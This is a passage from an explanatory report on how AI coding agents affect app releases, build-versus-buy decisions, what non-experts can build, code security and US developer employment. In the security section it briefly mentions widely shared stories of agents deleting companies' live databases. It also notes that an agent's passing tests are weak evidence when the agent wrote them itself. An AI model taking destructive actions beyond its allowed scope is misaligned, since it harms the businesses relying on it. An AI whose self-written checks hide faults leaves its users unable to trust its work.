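Google Play's recovery followed a long decline from more than 120,000 new apps a month in 2020, and Google removes so many apps that the figures are noisy. The fourth marketplace, SourceForge, mostly offers older kinds of desktop software and showed no acceleration. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before coding agents, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to make a difference.

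App releases in the first quarter of 2026 were 60 percent higher than a year earlier, according to separate figures from the app-data company Appfigures reported in MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026). All these counts miss websites, programs companies write for themselves, and improvements to apps already in the stores.

### Whether people use the new apps

Demirer and colleagues measured use by counting downloads on Google Play and Chrome, and ratings on the App Store, where they couldn't see downloads. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, many of which come preinstalled. For each month's new apps, they added up use in the first three months after release.

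Total use of iOS and Android apps stayed about level between 2024 and 2025 while the number of apps grew, so the average app was used less. This suggests that the extra apps did not meet a real need. The share of iOS apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent.

Poor quality is one possible reason. AI makes it easy to publish an app, but somebody still has to test it, polish it and adjust it to what users want. Now that code takes less work to write, people may also publish ideas that weren't worth building before. MacStories, which reviews apps for Apple devices, offers some evidence against this. Its writer has received a large number of requests for coverage since late 2025 and found that the proportion of good apps had hardly changed. But developers who write to reviewers probably take more care than most.

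Slow discovery is another possible reason. People need time to find a new app, and its developer needs several rounds of feedback to improve it. Demirer and colleagues had barely a year of data on apps from the agent era, and three months may be too short for users to find a good app. If this is the reason, apps released in 2025 should catch up later.

People may instead have no more attention to give. Search results and recommendations can feature only a limited number of apps, and a person who spends an hour on a new app usually takes that hour from something else. More apps would then split the same total use into smaller shares, however good they were. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. Careful engineering is scarce and valuable if quality is the problem, but if attention is the problem, better engineering would only help one app take users from another.

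Demirer and colleagues also argue that users gained little from switching to extra apps that suited them better. Such switching could have happened without raising total app use, but the better-suited apps would have reached at least a small audience, and the share of apps that did so fell.

That conclusion is too strong, because the number of apps with a small audience probably rose even as their share fell. On iOS, the share of new apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21 to 14 percent. If the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number with at least ten ratings rose by a third. Some users may therefore have found apps that suit them better, though the gain would be much smaller than the growth in releases suggests. Ratings are a rough measure of use, since many people use an app without rating it.

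The larger gap is that app stores leave out companies' internal programs and most of the business software they buy. Most developers work on those kinds of software, so flat use of new phone apps is weak evidence about the demand for their work. MacStories also reports that experienced developers are updating their existing apps faster, and the study would miss any resulting increase in use.

### Building against buying

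Companies' decisions about their own software matter more for most engineers. Malo and colleagues argue that AI agents could shift companies toward building software instead of buying it from vendors, because customers already know the task, own the data and can tell whether the answers are right. A customer also doesn't have to copy a whole commercial product. A team that only crops images and removes backgrounds needs a tool that does just those two things.

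They compare the full cost of each option over a fixed period:

cost of buying = price + integration + administration + cost of being locked in

cost of building = implementation + verification + migration + hosting + maintenance + expected cost of failure

Integration means connecting the product to the company's other systems, and migration means moving existing data into the new tool. Lock-in is costly if leaving the vendor later would be difficult. The expected cost of failure is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. A company should build when the total cost of building is lower than the total cost of buying, after allowing for things that are hard to price, such as convenience, control and trust.

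Malo and colleagues use the example of a department that pays for a screen recorder to capture, trim and share clips. They give no prices, so the figures in this table, which cover three years for 50 people, are invented.

| Buying | Cost | Building with agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, $15 a person a month | $27,000 | Implementation | $5,000 |
| Integration | $1,000 | Verification | $4,000 |
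| Administration | $2,000 | Migration | $1,000 |
| Being locked in | $0 | Hosting, $50 a month | $1,800 |
| | | Maintenance, 4 hours a month at $75 | $10,800 |
| | | Failure, a 10% chance of losing $20,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$30,000** | **Total** | **$24,600** |

If hiring developers to write the tool by hand had cost $60,000, building would have cost $79,600 in total, and nobody would have considered it. With agents, building is slightly cheaper than buying. If maintenance took six hours a month instead of four, the two options would cost the same. For a department of 20 people, the subscription would cost $10,800 and buying would be much cheaper, because the cost of building hardly depends on the number of users. The vendor could also keep the customer by cutting its price by 20 percent.

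Implementation accounts for only a fifth of the cost of building in this example, so eliminating implementation costs entirely would save just another $5,000. Further savings would have to come from cheaper checking and upkeep. Malo and colleagues leave open whether better agents would also lower those costs.

A real case has the same mix of costs. Lucid, a software company, compared commercial tools for researching customer accounts, then built one called Archie using its own data. Its published account mentions charges for AI models, code review, security work and uncertainty about maintenance. The account comes from a company that sells software for product managers, and nobody has audited the savings.

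### Whether customers have stopped buying

The national figures show no sign of a move away from bought software. Packaged software (finished products that firms buy) rose from 46.3 percent of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, according to official data that Malo and colleagues analysed. The share of software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. The remainder, mostly custom software commissioned from outside developers, therefore fell from 39.7 to 37.1 percent.

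These shares could miss much of the software that firms build for themselves. Statisticians value in-house software by what firms pay the people who develop it. If the same developers use agents to build twice as many tools, the official value of in-house software doesn't change. A tool that an accountant makes in an afternoon may not be counted at all. The figures also stop at the end of 2025, before most of the surge in activity on GitHub.

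Installs of commercial programs have also grown, according to Malo and colleagues' data from Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Yearly installs of Postman, which developers use to test connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026. Installs of the note-taking program Notion rose from 6,140 to 60,782, and AppFlowy, a free alternative, had only 2.4 percent as many installs as Notion. Bruno, a free alternative to Postman, had 54 percent as many as Postman, but Bruno's developers created it before ChatGPT, and Postman kept growing alongside it. The data don't show how many users paid, and they cover only Homebrew users who agreed to share them.

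The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Of these, 32 percent said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because its own staff could make a substitute with coding agents.

That is a large share of organisations, but the dropped purchases could be a tiny share of the total. If every organisation considered 50 purchases a year and 32 percent of organisations dropped one, total purchases would fall by less than 1 percent. The survey didn't cover how much money was involved or whether the home-made tools worked and stayed in use. Respondents may also have attributed dropped purchases to agents when they would have dropped them anyway to save money.

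In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 13,338 respondents who build software in-house said what they build it for. Small scripts were the most common answer, at 77.3 percent, followed by internal tools for their team, at 63.0 percent. Only 18.6 percent said they were replacing paid vendors. The respondents were developers who chose to take part, so their answers can't be compared directly with McKinsey's. Malo and colleagues propose repeating the question to test whether customers are really switching, with a rise above 18.6 percent by 2028 as the sign that they are.

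Some customers may also be doing without freelancers. On Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, the number of active buyers fell by 21.9 percent in a year and marketplace revenue fell by 15.5 percent. Fiverr's managers partly blamed AI for weaker demand for the work that is easiest to automate. The value of work sold through Upwork, a similar marketplace, fell by only 3.6 percent. Both sites sell many services besides software, so developers' share of the decline is unknown.

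### Clones of Photoshop and Word

A customer who doesn't want to build a program from scratch can adapt a free one. Malo and colleagues picked 12 commercial products and searched for open-source projects that do the same job. They found 575 candidates, a third of them created after February 2025. The true number is probably lower because they matched projects to products partly by keyword. All six candidates to replace Screen Studio, a simple screen recorder, appeared after February 2025, which fits the idea that narrow tools are the easiest to replace.

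In the most ambitious attempt, a group of developers started 12 open-source programs, together called the Craft suite, between September 30 and October 7, 2026. They modelled them on seven Adobe design programs, including Photoshop, Premiere Pro and Acrobat, on Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and on the engineering program AutoCAD and the music program Pro Tools. After 12 days of public work, the suite had 2.6 million lines of code. At least 61 percent of its commits credit an AI model as co-author, and each program includes a file with instructions for AI agents to work autonomously and consult a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets.

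The suite's own plans list nine of the programs as alpha and three as pre-alpha, meaning early and unfinished, and rate them a median of 50 percent ready for real work. Press reviews mentioned missing features and heavy memory use. Critics also raise legal doubts about whether the suite is a "clean-room" project, as its developers call it. The term normally means that the people writing a copy never see the original's code.

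The suite's files had 4.1 million downloads, but that count includes automatic updates, and a download doesn't mean that anyone cancelled a subscription. The suite is better evidence about the cost of code than about the market for software. Vendors like Adobe also sell reliability, support and compatibility with the files that everyone else uses, none of which the agents produced in 12 days.

### Consequences for developers' work

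If total app use stays flat as more apps are published, the money available to pay developers would be limited. When revenue follows use, doubling the number of apps halves the average revenue per app, which then covers only half as much development work. This resembles the earlier case with a price elasticity of demand of one, in which all the developers keep their jobs, except that AI companies take part of the money, leaving somewhat less for developers. The reasoning applies to consumer apps, where users' time is limited and many products are already free, so cheaper development hardly changes what users pay.

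Forgone purchases are different because the customer still wants the software. Customers who build their own tools repeat one another's work, while a vendor can serve one more customer with hardly any extra work. If 1,000 departments each built the screen recorder in the example, and each copy needed four hours of maintenance a month, the total would be 4,000 hours a month, or the work of about 25 full-time engineers. One vendor could probably maintain a single product for all of them with fewer engineers. The departments would spend less in total than they would on subscriptions, but more of the money would go to technical work, because subscriptions also pay for sales, marketing and profit.

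Software vendors' engineers could lose work even if few customers build their own software. Malo and colleagues point out that a believable threat to build can push a vendor's prices down before it loses a sale. The vendor would then have less money for engineers, and customers would not have created any new engineering work to make up for it.

The small scripts and team tools in the Stack Overflow survey are the best evidence here of unmet demand. Most of their makers say they aren't replacing a paid product, so many of these tools probably meet needs that no vendor served. But a useful script that takes an agent a few minutes to write adds very little paid work. There is more work in checking, connecting and maintaining the tools that companies come to depend on. Engineers will get that work only if the accountants, scientists and managers who commission the tools can't do it themselves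 with an agent's help.

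## Tests and case reports: what people without engineering skills can build

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models, measure what an agent can do when it has an exact description of what to build and a reliable test of the result. An accountant who wants a tool for matching invoices to payments usually has neither, and may get much less from the same agent. Employers pay engineers partly to supply that description and test.

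### Results on well-defined tasks

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the best-known measure of agents' ability, the length of the tasks they can complete. METR timed skilled professionals on most of its hundred-odd tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person.

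GPT-4's horizon was four minutes. Since 2023 the horizon of the leading models has doubled about every 129 days, which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year, according to Malo and colleagues. The longest estimate, for a model released in April 2026, is 17.4 hours, though METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The series does not include the stronger models released since then.

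An eight-hour horizon describes what a new recruit could do in eight hours, not an engineer's usual day of work, because the people METR timed had never seen the project before. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running tests on it.

Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* tests something closer to what a non-expert wants from an agent. Each model gets an everyday-language description of a web app, less than a page long, and has up to five hours to build it. One of the apps is a site where people post short messages and follow each other. An automated tester then clicks through the finished app, signing up, posting and searching. A model's score is the share of tests each app passes, averaged across its apps.

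On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 84 percent, and each app cost about $22 and took 41 minutes. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79 percent at about $3 per app. Each app faces between 20 and 60 tests, so an app with the leading score would fail between three and ten. No model consistently produces apps that pass every test.

The score also depends on how strict the grading is. Until November, an app passed a test if 90 percent of the steps worked, and the best score in October was 92 percent. Vals AI then regraded the same apps, passing a test only if every step worked, and all scores fell. The stricter rule better reflects what users need, because a checkout that fails at the final step is useless.

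The benchmark also does several jobs that a non-expert would have to do alone.

| Step | What the benchmark provides | What a non-expert has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stating requirements | A description that product managers and engineers have reviewed | Work out what the app should do, including in unusual cases |
| Noticing errors | Tests that engineers have checked | Try the app and judge the results |
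| Security | Nothing, because the score doesn't measure it | Know what could go wrong, or whom to ask |
| Deployment | A prepared computer on which the app runs | Put the app online and keep it running |
| Connecting to other systems | Database, payment and email services, already set up | Get accounts and permissions, and move real data |
| Upkeep | Nothing, because the test ends once the app is built | Fix and change the app for as long as people use it |

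### What a 50 percent success rate is worth

An agent that succeeds half the time can be useful to an engineer and harmful to somebody who can't tell which half failed. Suppose a tool is worth $1,000 if it works and costs $3,000 if it is wrong and people rely on it. If p is the agent's chance of success and q is the share of faulty tools that the user catches before relying on them, the expected value is

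p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × (1 − q) × $3,000 − the cost of checking

If the agent succeeds half the time, a user who can't check its work loses $1,000 per tool on average. An engineer who spends $200 checking each tool and catches 90 percent of the faulty ones gains $150 on average, and could gain more by repairing the failures. The user who can't check needs the agent to succeed 75 percent of the time to break even. These figures are invented, but they show why the two people should give the agent different tasks.

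In METR's data, the model with a 17.4-hour horizon at 50 percent success has a horizon of only 3.1 hours at 80 percent. A person who needs the agent to be right four times out of five would have to stick to tasks less than a fifth as long.

Retrying a failed task often doesn't help. An agent using GPT-5, which succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours, was tested on tasks that take between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Another attempt can turn a failure into a success only on the mixed tasks, and someone still has to recognise the success. An engineer may learn which tasks are hopeless, but a non-expert could keep paying for failed attempts.

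What people without engineering skills can safely build depends on how visible and how harmful the failures are. Anyone can notice a button that does nothing, and a faulty packing list does little harm. But a payroll tool that miscalculates overtime for one group of employees looks the same as a correct one until somebody complains.

### From a vague request to an app that lasts

The descriptions in Vals AI's benchmark are longer than what people typically type into a vibe-coding tool. Vals AI wrote them so that independent developers could each build an app that passes every test. A person with a vaguer idea leaves the agent to guess, and agents seldom ask for clarification. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that in logs of Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask in only about 3 percent of turns.

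People don't need technical vocabulary to write a good request. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) cites a study of novices' prompts in which the information in a prompt predicted success better than its vocabulary did. Rewording a prompt without adding information rarely helped. The difficulty is knowing what information is missing, such as what a booking app should do when two people reserve the last place at the same moment.

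Errors also appear when users change an app that already works. *FlowCheck* (2026), which presents a tool that helps users state and check what they want, had three AI systems build four small apps, then add a feature to each, reorganise it and change a feature. It found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and every system. The researchers could recognise the failures because they had written down what each app should do before the systems built it, which few ordinary users would think to do.

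Non-experts know that AI-written code can be faulty. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, including people who couldn't code, novices and professionals. All three groups had similar views of the code's strengths and weaknesses, but their ability to evaluate, debug and verify it depended on experience. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes an earlier study in which one non-professional pasted 31 error messages in a row into the tool, hoping it would fix them. In the 2025 paper's own observations of 13 professionals, 9 reviewed every change the agent made.

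Even agents have trouble deploying software and connecting it to other systems. When Vals AI's staff read their benchmark's logs, they found that most models failed at first to install the software they needed. Weaker models often got stuck connecting the app's user interface to its database. An agent can keep trying until it succeeds, but it can't decide whether the accountant's tool should have access to the company's bank records. Malo and colleagues also cite a benchmark, SaaSBench, in which agents still struggled to configure and connect business systems with many parts.

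Upkeep may be the hardest step to hand over to AI. *vibench a benchmark on vibe coding* tested nine models on building apps and then extending them. Adding a feature to a sound existing program was easier than building a program from scratch, but seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own earlier work, because errors accumulated. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, built a fully correct app on the first try 46 percent of the time, and newer models would probably do better. But if errors keep accumulating, a non-expert's app could become harder to change with every request.

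### Security and documented failures

Narayanan and Kapoor cite SWE-chat figures showing that 44 percent of agents' code survived into commits and that vibe-coded commits introduced vulnerabilities at nine times the human-only rate. Those figures come from the first release of the data, in April 2026. Using the September release, which has more than three times as many sessions, Baumann and colleagues put the survival rate at 59 percent and the vulnerability rate at 3.8 times the human-only rate. Agents may have improved, but the sample also changed. It grew from 205 projects to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85 to 69 percent.

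Baumann and colleagues counted vulnerabilities by scanning the code before and after each commit with a program that searches for known dangerous patterns. Vibe-coded commits introduced about one vulnerability per 2,100 lines, compared with about one per 8,300 for commits written entirely by people. When a person and an agent each wrote part of the code, the rate was one per 6,700, almost as low as for people alone. A developer's involvement therefore seems to matter more than whether an agent wrote some of the code, although developers may choose to vibe code riskier kinds of program.

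These figures provide little direct evidence about non-experts, because the users were open-source developers. Baumann and colleagues count a session as vibe coding if the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, whether or not the developer read it. The developers objected to the agent's work about as often in vibe-coding sessions as in the others. They committed 65 percent of the agent's code in vibe-coding sessions, compared with 56 percent when they shared the writing with it. Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether the code was better or the developers were less careful. Someone with no way to judge the code would presumably accept even more of it.

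Other evidence on security is more favourable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares pull requests from five agents with people's. No type of vulnerability was more common in the agents' work overall. Passwords and keys were written directly into the code in 0.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.2 percent of people's, though the rate for Claude Code was 3.3 percent.

Ordinary programming experience may not protect against security mistakes either. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed coding sessions in which only two participants caught security problems that the task didn't mention, and one of them had learned to program in the AI era. Years of experience didn't predict who would notice, but knowing about the specific kind of security problem did seem to help, as did habitually asking the AI about security. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*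 (2026), in which some participants had access to Google's Gemini, found no statistically significant difference in the security of code written by people with and without a security background. Both results suggest that many engineers would miss the same flaws as a non-expert, so a company that wants secure software needs someone with security knowledge in particular.

Nobody knows how often apps built by non-experts fail in use. Michels and colleagues collected security failures in deployed vibe-coded apps but stopped adding cases once they saw a pattern, so their collection shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. Narayanan and Kapoor think the widely shared stories of agents deleting companies' live databases are news because such incidents are unusual. They also call the lack of data on poorly supervised agents one of the most critical gaps in the evidence.

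### Comparing people who use the same tools

Research on vibe coding rarely compares novices with experts directly. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found 144 sources that addressed a particular audience. Of these, 78 percent were about novices or non-programmers and 53 percent were about experts, with some covering both. The review recorded only whom each source addressed, so it does not show how the two groups' results differ.

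In one of the better tests, Thorgeirsson and colleagues had 100 students build small web apps by writing prompts, trying out the result and asking for changes, without seeing the code. Each student also took tests of computer science, writing and general reasoning. App quality had a correlation of 0.39 with computer science scores and 0.29 with writing scores. Computer science scores still predicted app quality after the researchers controlled for general reasoning.

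Knowing how programs work therefore seems to help even when people can't work on the code directly. It may help them describe what they want in terms of the data a program must store, or guess why something broke. But a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation between students. The apps were also small and visual, so their faults were relatively easy to see.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed a much larger sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript, inferred the user's occupation, rated their expertise in the task and judged whether they had got what they wanted. A session counted as a verified success only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests, matching commits or the user's confirmation.

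| Sessions | Verified success |
|---|---|
| User rated a novice at the task | 15% |
| User rated intermediate or better | 28–33% |
| Writing or changing code, software-related occupations | 34% |
| Writing or changing code, all other occupations | 29% |

In these figures, understanding the problem matters much more than being a programmer. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must follow counts as an expert at that task, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner. Expertise made the most difference in sessions where something had gone wrong. Novices gave up on 19 percent of those sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

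The true gap between engineers and others may well be wider than five points. Lawyers and managers who choose to use a programming tool are probably more technical than their colleagues. They may also attempt easier tasks than engineers do, and Anthropic's adjustments for task type and value would only partly correct for this. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened after a session ended. Passing tests is weak evidence of a correct result if the agent wrote the tests, and a non-expert is less likely to notice when the tests check the wrong thing.

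The link with expertise may also be partly circular. The AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A user whose session was going badly could look like a novice for that reason alone.

### Experts in other fields

In some cases, knowledge of a subject can replace some engineering skill. Malo and colleagues describe a physicist who supervised an agent while it wrote CLAX-PT, a scientific program. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist saw that one of its calculations was physically invalid. A software engineer without training in physics might well have trusted the tests.

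A professor of primary-school studies built an app for managing school trips with Google AI Studio, which produces apps from written descriptions. According to *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026), which she co-wrote, she wrote the specification, tested the app and had its bugs corrected. The paper treats this as proof that almost anybody can vibe code, but it is one success by an enthusiast who had completed an online course in Google's AI tools and built more than 20 other things during it. The app is still a realistic example of unmet demand, since few software companies would have built one for a single group of teachers.

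Both people could judge the result because it concerned their own work. Neither case shows that they could have secured the program, connected it to other systems or kept it running for years. Malo and colleagues similarly argue that domain knowledge helps people specify a tool and catch its errors, but that connecting and operating it still takes software engineering.

Trained developers have also moved beyond the programming languages they know. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* covers 5,346 developers on GitHub over 28 months. In the month they first used Claude Code, the number of languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Specialists took up two to three times as many new languages as equally active generalists. About two thirds of the rise remained after the researchers excluded every commit that credited Claude.

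Claude may not have caused the whole rise, because a developer who has just decided to write an app in an unfamiliar language has a good reason to start using an agent. The paper also doesn't claim that the developers learned the new languages. In its model, an agent's code is worth nothing to a developer who can't specify and verify it. General engineering judgement carries over between languages, and the agent supplies the language-specific knowledge. Engineers whose pay depends on knowing a rare language may therefore face more competition from other engineers well before accountants can replace them.

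### Earlier promises that everyone would program

People have expected programming to become a universal skill before. Thorgeirsson and colleagues quote a description of COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, as "an English language programming system designed for non-professional programmers". Narayanan and Kapoor note similar hopes for FORTRAN and for SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and say those hopes never came true. They think the hard part has always been having the judgement to make good decisions and stay accountable for them, not learning the syntax. They are betting that lawyers, for example, won't take over building legal software from engineers.

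COBOL looked like English, but the programmer still had to spell out every step. An agent accepts an incomplete request and fills in the rest, so a person can get a working program without having thought the program through. Agents also run the program, read the error messages and fix many of the faults, so they do much more of an engineer's job than writing syntax. Many non-programmers already use these tools. Replit, whose platform builds apps from descriptions, reports more than 40 million users, and its chief executive has said that 75 percent of users never write a line of code.

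The same feature creates a new problem. A COBOL program with a missing instruction would often fail or give an obviously wrong answer, but an agent makes a plausible choice and continues, so the user may never learn that there was a decision to make.

The spreadsheet is a better precedent for what non-experts might achieve. Millions of people who don't consider themselves programmers use formulas to build budgets and schedules, though many of their spreadsheets contain mistakes. This works partly because the numbers are visible and the user knows roughly what they should be. Spreadsheets took over much small-scale calculation, and the number of professional developers kept growing. Agents could have a similar effect, but they can build much larger programs, including ones whose errors nobody sees.

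### What the gap is worth to engineers

If the gap stays about as wide as it is now, non-experts will build many prototypes and small tools, and engineers will make the important ones safe and dependable. That would raise the value of checking, security and integration relative to writing code. But someone who can't see a fault has no reason to pay an engineer to fix it, so many customers may call one only after a failure, or when an employer, insurer or regulator requires a review.

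The gap could narrow if agents make fewer mistakes, or if tools like FlowCheck help users find the mistakes themselves. The evidence that this is happening is mixed. In Anthropic's data, success rates rose over seven months for both software workers and others, but the gap between them stayed the same. METR's measure implies faster change, because more reliable agents are most helpful to people who can't check the agents' work. If the 80 percent horizon also doubled every 129 days from its level of 3.1 hours in April 2026, it would pass a 40-hour working week in about August 2027. But this extrapolates from tidy tasks that leave out much of a week of real work.

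A narrower gap would hurt some engineers and help others. Freelancers and junior staff who build small apps from clear requests would compete with their own customers, and according to Autor and Thompson's theory, pay for that work would fall as more people became able to do it. Engineers responsible for the systems those apps connect to might have more work, since every home-made tool that reads a company's customer records adds to what they must secure and keep running.

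If the gap closed, a pharmacist could get the same dosing tool from an agent as an engineer could, just as secure and well maintained. Engineers would earn a premium only for what they know about pharmacies, or for accepting legal responsibility for the tool. Demand for software could be highly elastic without adding any engineering jobs, because pharmacists would be making the software.

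## National statistics: employment of software developers since 2022

The United States employs more software developers than it did before ChatGPT's release, even though agents now write much of the new code and non-experts can build some tools for themselves. Employment in coding jobs as a whole has grown more slowly than it used to. AI is one possible reason, but a lot else changed for technology companies in 2022.

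### A record number of developers

Bessen puts the number of US software developers at a record 2.5 million in February 2026. That is over 400,000, or about 19 percent, more than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Bessen measures software output as the value of the software the country produces, adjusted for price changes, not as the number of commits or releases. Output per developer rose by 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. Total output rose faster, by about 9.3 percent a year.

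The number of developers is total output divided by output per developer, so its growth follows from the other two rates:

growth in jobs = (1 + growth in output) / (1 + growth in output per developer) − 1

If software output grows by 9.3 percent a year and output per developer by 6.0 percent, the number of developers grows by 3.1 percent a year. That would have added only about 200,000 developers since the release of ChatGPT, half the rise that Bessen reports. With 6.0 percent growth in output per developer, the rise in headcount since 2022 would require output to have grown by nearly 12 percent a year. Bessen doesn't say which years the 9.3 percent covers, and it is probably an average for the whole period since 2003. If so, the number of developers grew by about 5 percent a year over that period, roughly the same pace as since 2022.

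Job title changes explain little of the rise in developer employment. The household survey shows about 70,000 fewer full-time programmers than in 2022. Even if all 70,000 had become developers, they would account for only about a sixth of the 400,000 increase.

### Why these figures don't show how elastic demand is

Dividing 9.3 by 6.0 gives 1.55. Treating this as a price elasticity of demand above one assumes that productivity caused all the growth in output.

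If higher incomes, new devices and the AI boom would have raised orders for software by 5 percent a year even without productivity gains, then productivity explains only the other 4.3 points of growth, and the elasticity is about 0.7. Employment still grows by about 3 percent a year, but it would have grown by 5 percent without the productivity gains. The same statistics are therefore consistent with productivity gains either raising or lowering developer employment.

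The result also depends on the price index that statisticians use to convert spending on software into a quantity. To build it, they must judge how much better a new version of a program is than the old one. If the index exaggerated the fall in software prices by two percentage points a year, the true growth rates would be about 7.3 percent for output and 4.0 percent for output per developer. Job growth would be almost the same, but the apparent elasticity would rise from 1.55 to 1.8. An error in the index that began in 2022 could also create a false jump in productivity or hide a real one. Bessen describes the data since 2022 as only suggestive because they cover so few years.

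### Fewer coding jobs than expected

Crane and Soto tried to estimate how many coding jobs there would have been without a shock specific to coders. They identified coding occupations by skill instead of job title, using the Labor Department's occupational database, which rates the importance of programming in most occupations from 1 to 5. They estimated ratings for the rest, roughly a tenth of occupations. They counted every occupation rated above 2.76 as coding, which includes web developers and narrowly excludes managers of computer departments, rated 2.75.

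Narayanan and Kapoor object that the resulting group is much broader than coding. It includes physicists, statistical assistants and people who program machine tools, but developers, programmers, computer scientists and web developers make up almost four fifths of it.

Before ChatGPT's release, employment of coders grew by 4.9 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent for all private employment. Since then it has grown by about 1 percent a year. Part of the slowdown may have occurred because the industries that employ coders stopped hiring staff of all kinds.

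To separate changes specific to coders from changes across their industries, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coding jobs would have grown if they had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries. Suppose that 60 of every 100 coders work for software firms and 40 work for banks. If the software firms' other staff grows by 5 percent and the banks' other staff doesn't grow, the number of coders should grow by 3 percent. If it stays the same, the 3-point shortfall is specific to coders.

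By this measure, growth in coding jobs has been 3.2 percentage points a year lower since November 2022 than before, with a standard error of 0.6. From a starting point of 5.7 million jobs, that amounts to about 500,000 missing jobs over three years. Crane and Soto don't interpret this as 500,000 jobs lost to AI. Many of the people affected would have found other work, and some may be using their coding skills in occupations not counted as coding jobs, such as management.

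The method can also overstate the jobs lost to a technology, as one of the historical cases used to check it shows. The number of US bank tellers stayed about level from 1980 while the rest of banking grew, so the method correctly detects that cash machines replaced tellers' work. But cash machines also made branches cheaper to run, which helped banks open more of them. The method assumes that teller employment would otherwise have grown with the industry, even if cash machines caused some of that growth. If AI is helping software companies expand, the 500,000 figure overstates how much AI has reduced coder employment.

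### The result depends on who counts as a coder

Crane and Soto repeated the calculation with different groups of occupations.

| Occupations counted | Change in annual growth after November 2022 (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main group, 3.7% of US employment | −3.2 | 0.6 |
| Main group without software developers | −4.2 | 0.9 |
| A group about half the size | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| A group about a quarter larger | −1.9 | 1.1 |

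The slowdown is larger when software developers are excluded, so developers slowed less than other coders. The half-sized group is the closest to what most people mean by software engineers. By Crane and Soto's ranking, it would consist mostly of developers and programmers, along with network and database administrators. Its slowdown is 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. The slowdown becomes a gain of 1.7 points when Crane and Soto leave out 2022 and 2023, which they do because nobody knows exactly when AI began to matter.

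They built the main group to be large enough to measure and focused enough to show an effect, so they don't necessarily expect the result to hold under other definitions. The result is weaker for the half-sized group because the estimate itself is smaller, while the standard error is about the same as for the main group. The evidence that something has held back coding jobs since 2022 is therefore fairly good for coders broadly but weak for software developers in particular.

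### How both findings can be true

Coding jobs grew about 1 percent a year, from 5.7 million to about 5.9 million in three years. Crane and Soto's estimate implies that there would have been about 6.4 million without the slowdown.

Together, Bessen's figures and theirs suggest that the other coding occupations lost roughly 200,000 jobs, since developers gained 400,000 while the whole coding group gained fewer than 200,000. This comparison is rough because the figures may rest on different adjustments to the survey totals, but it fits the finding that the slowdown is worse when developers are excluded. Employers may be replacing people who mainly carry out instructions with people who also decide what to build, or they may be giving the same people a new title.

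The number of developers has grown at about its earlier pace on Bessen's figures, and perhaps slightly more slowly on Crane and Soto's. If AI had raised developers' productivity and demand for software were highly elastic, the number should have grown faster than before. Neither finding therefore shows that AI has increased the number of developers.

### What else changed in 2022

The slowdown in coding jobs can be dated only loosely to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When Crane and Soto used a statistical test to estimate when it began, the result was June 2022, five months earlier, though they suspect that the test merged the end of the pandemic with a later change. On their chart, the gap between actual and expected coding jobs widens significantly only in mid-2024, when most developers using AI had autocomplete and chatbots, not agents. Employers could have frozen hiring before the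 tools were good enough, expecting that they soon would be.

As a check, Crane and Soto applied the same method to the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI and found no clear slowdown. This makes a general economic cause less likely, but it doesn't count against the several possible causes that affected mainly technology workers.

Interest rates are the most obvious factor. Pallás (2026) points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* that the US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022 and took them from 0.08 to 5.33 percent in about a year and a half. A software project costs money now and earns it back later. At a zero interest rate, a project that costs $1 million and returns $1.2 million in five years is worth doing. At 5.33 percent, that $1.2 million is worth only about $926,000 today, so the company would lose money.

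Companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, when people spent more time and money online. The industries that employ the most coders grew even faster than before, then stalled.

| Average annual growth in employment | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Software publishers | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
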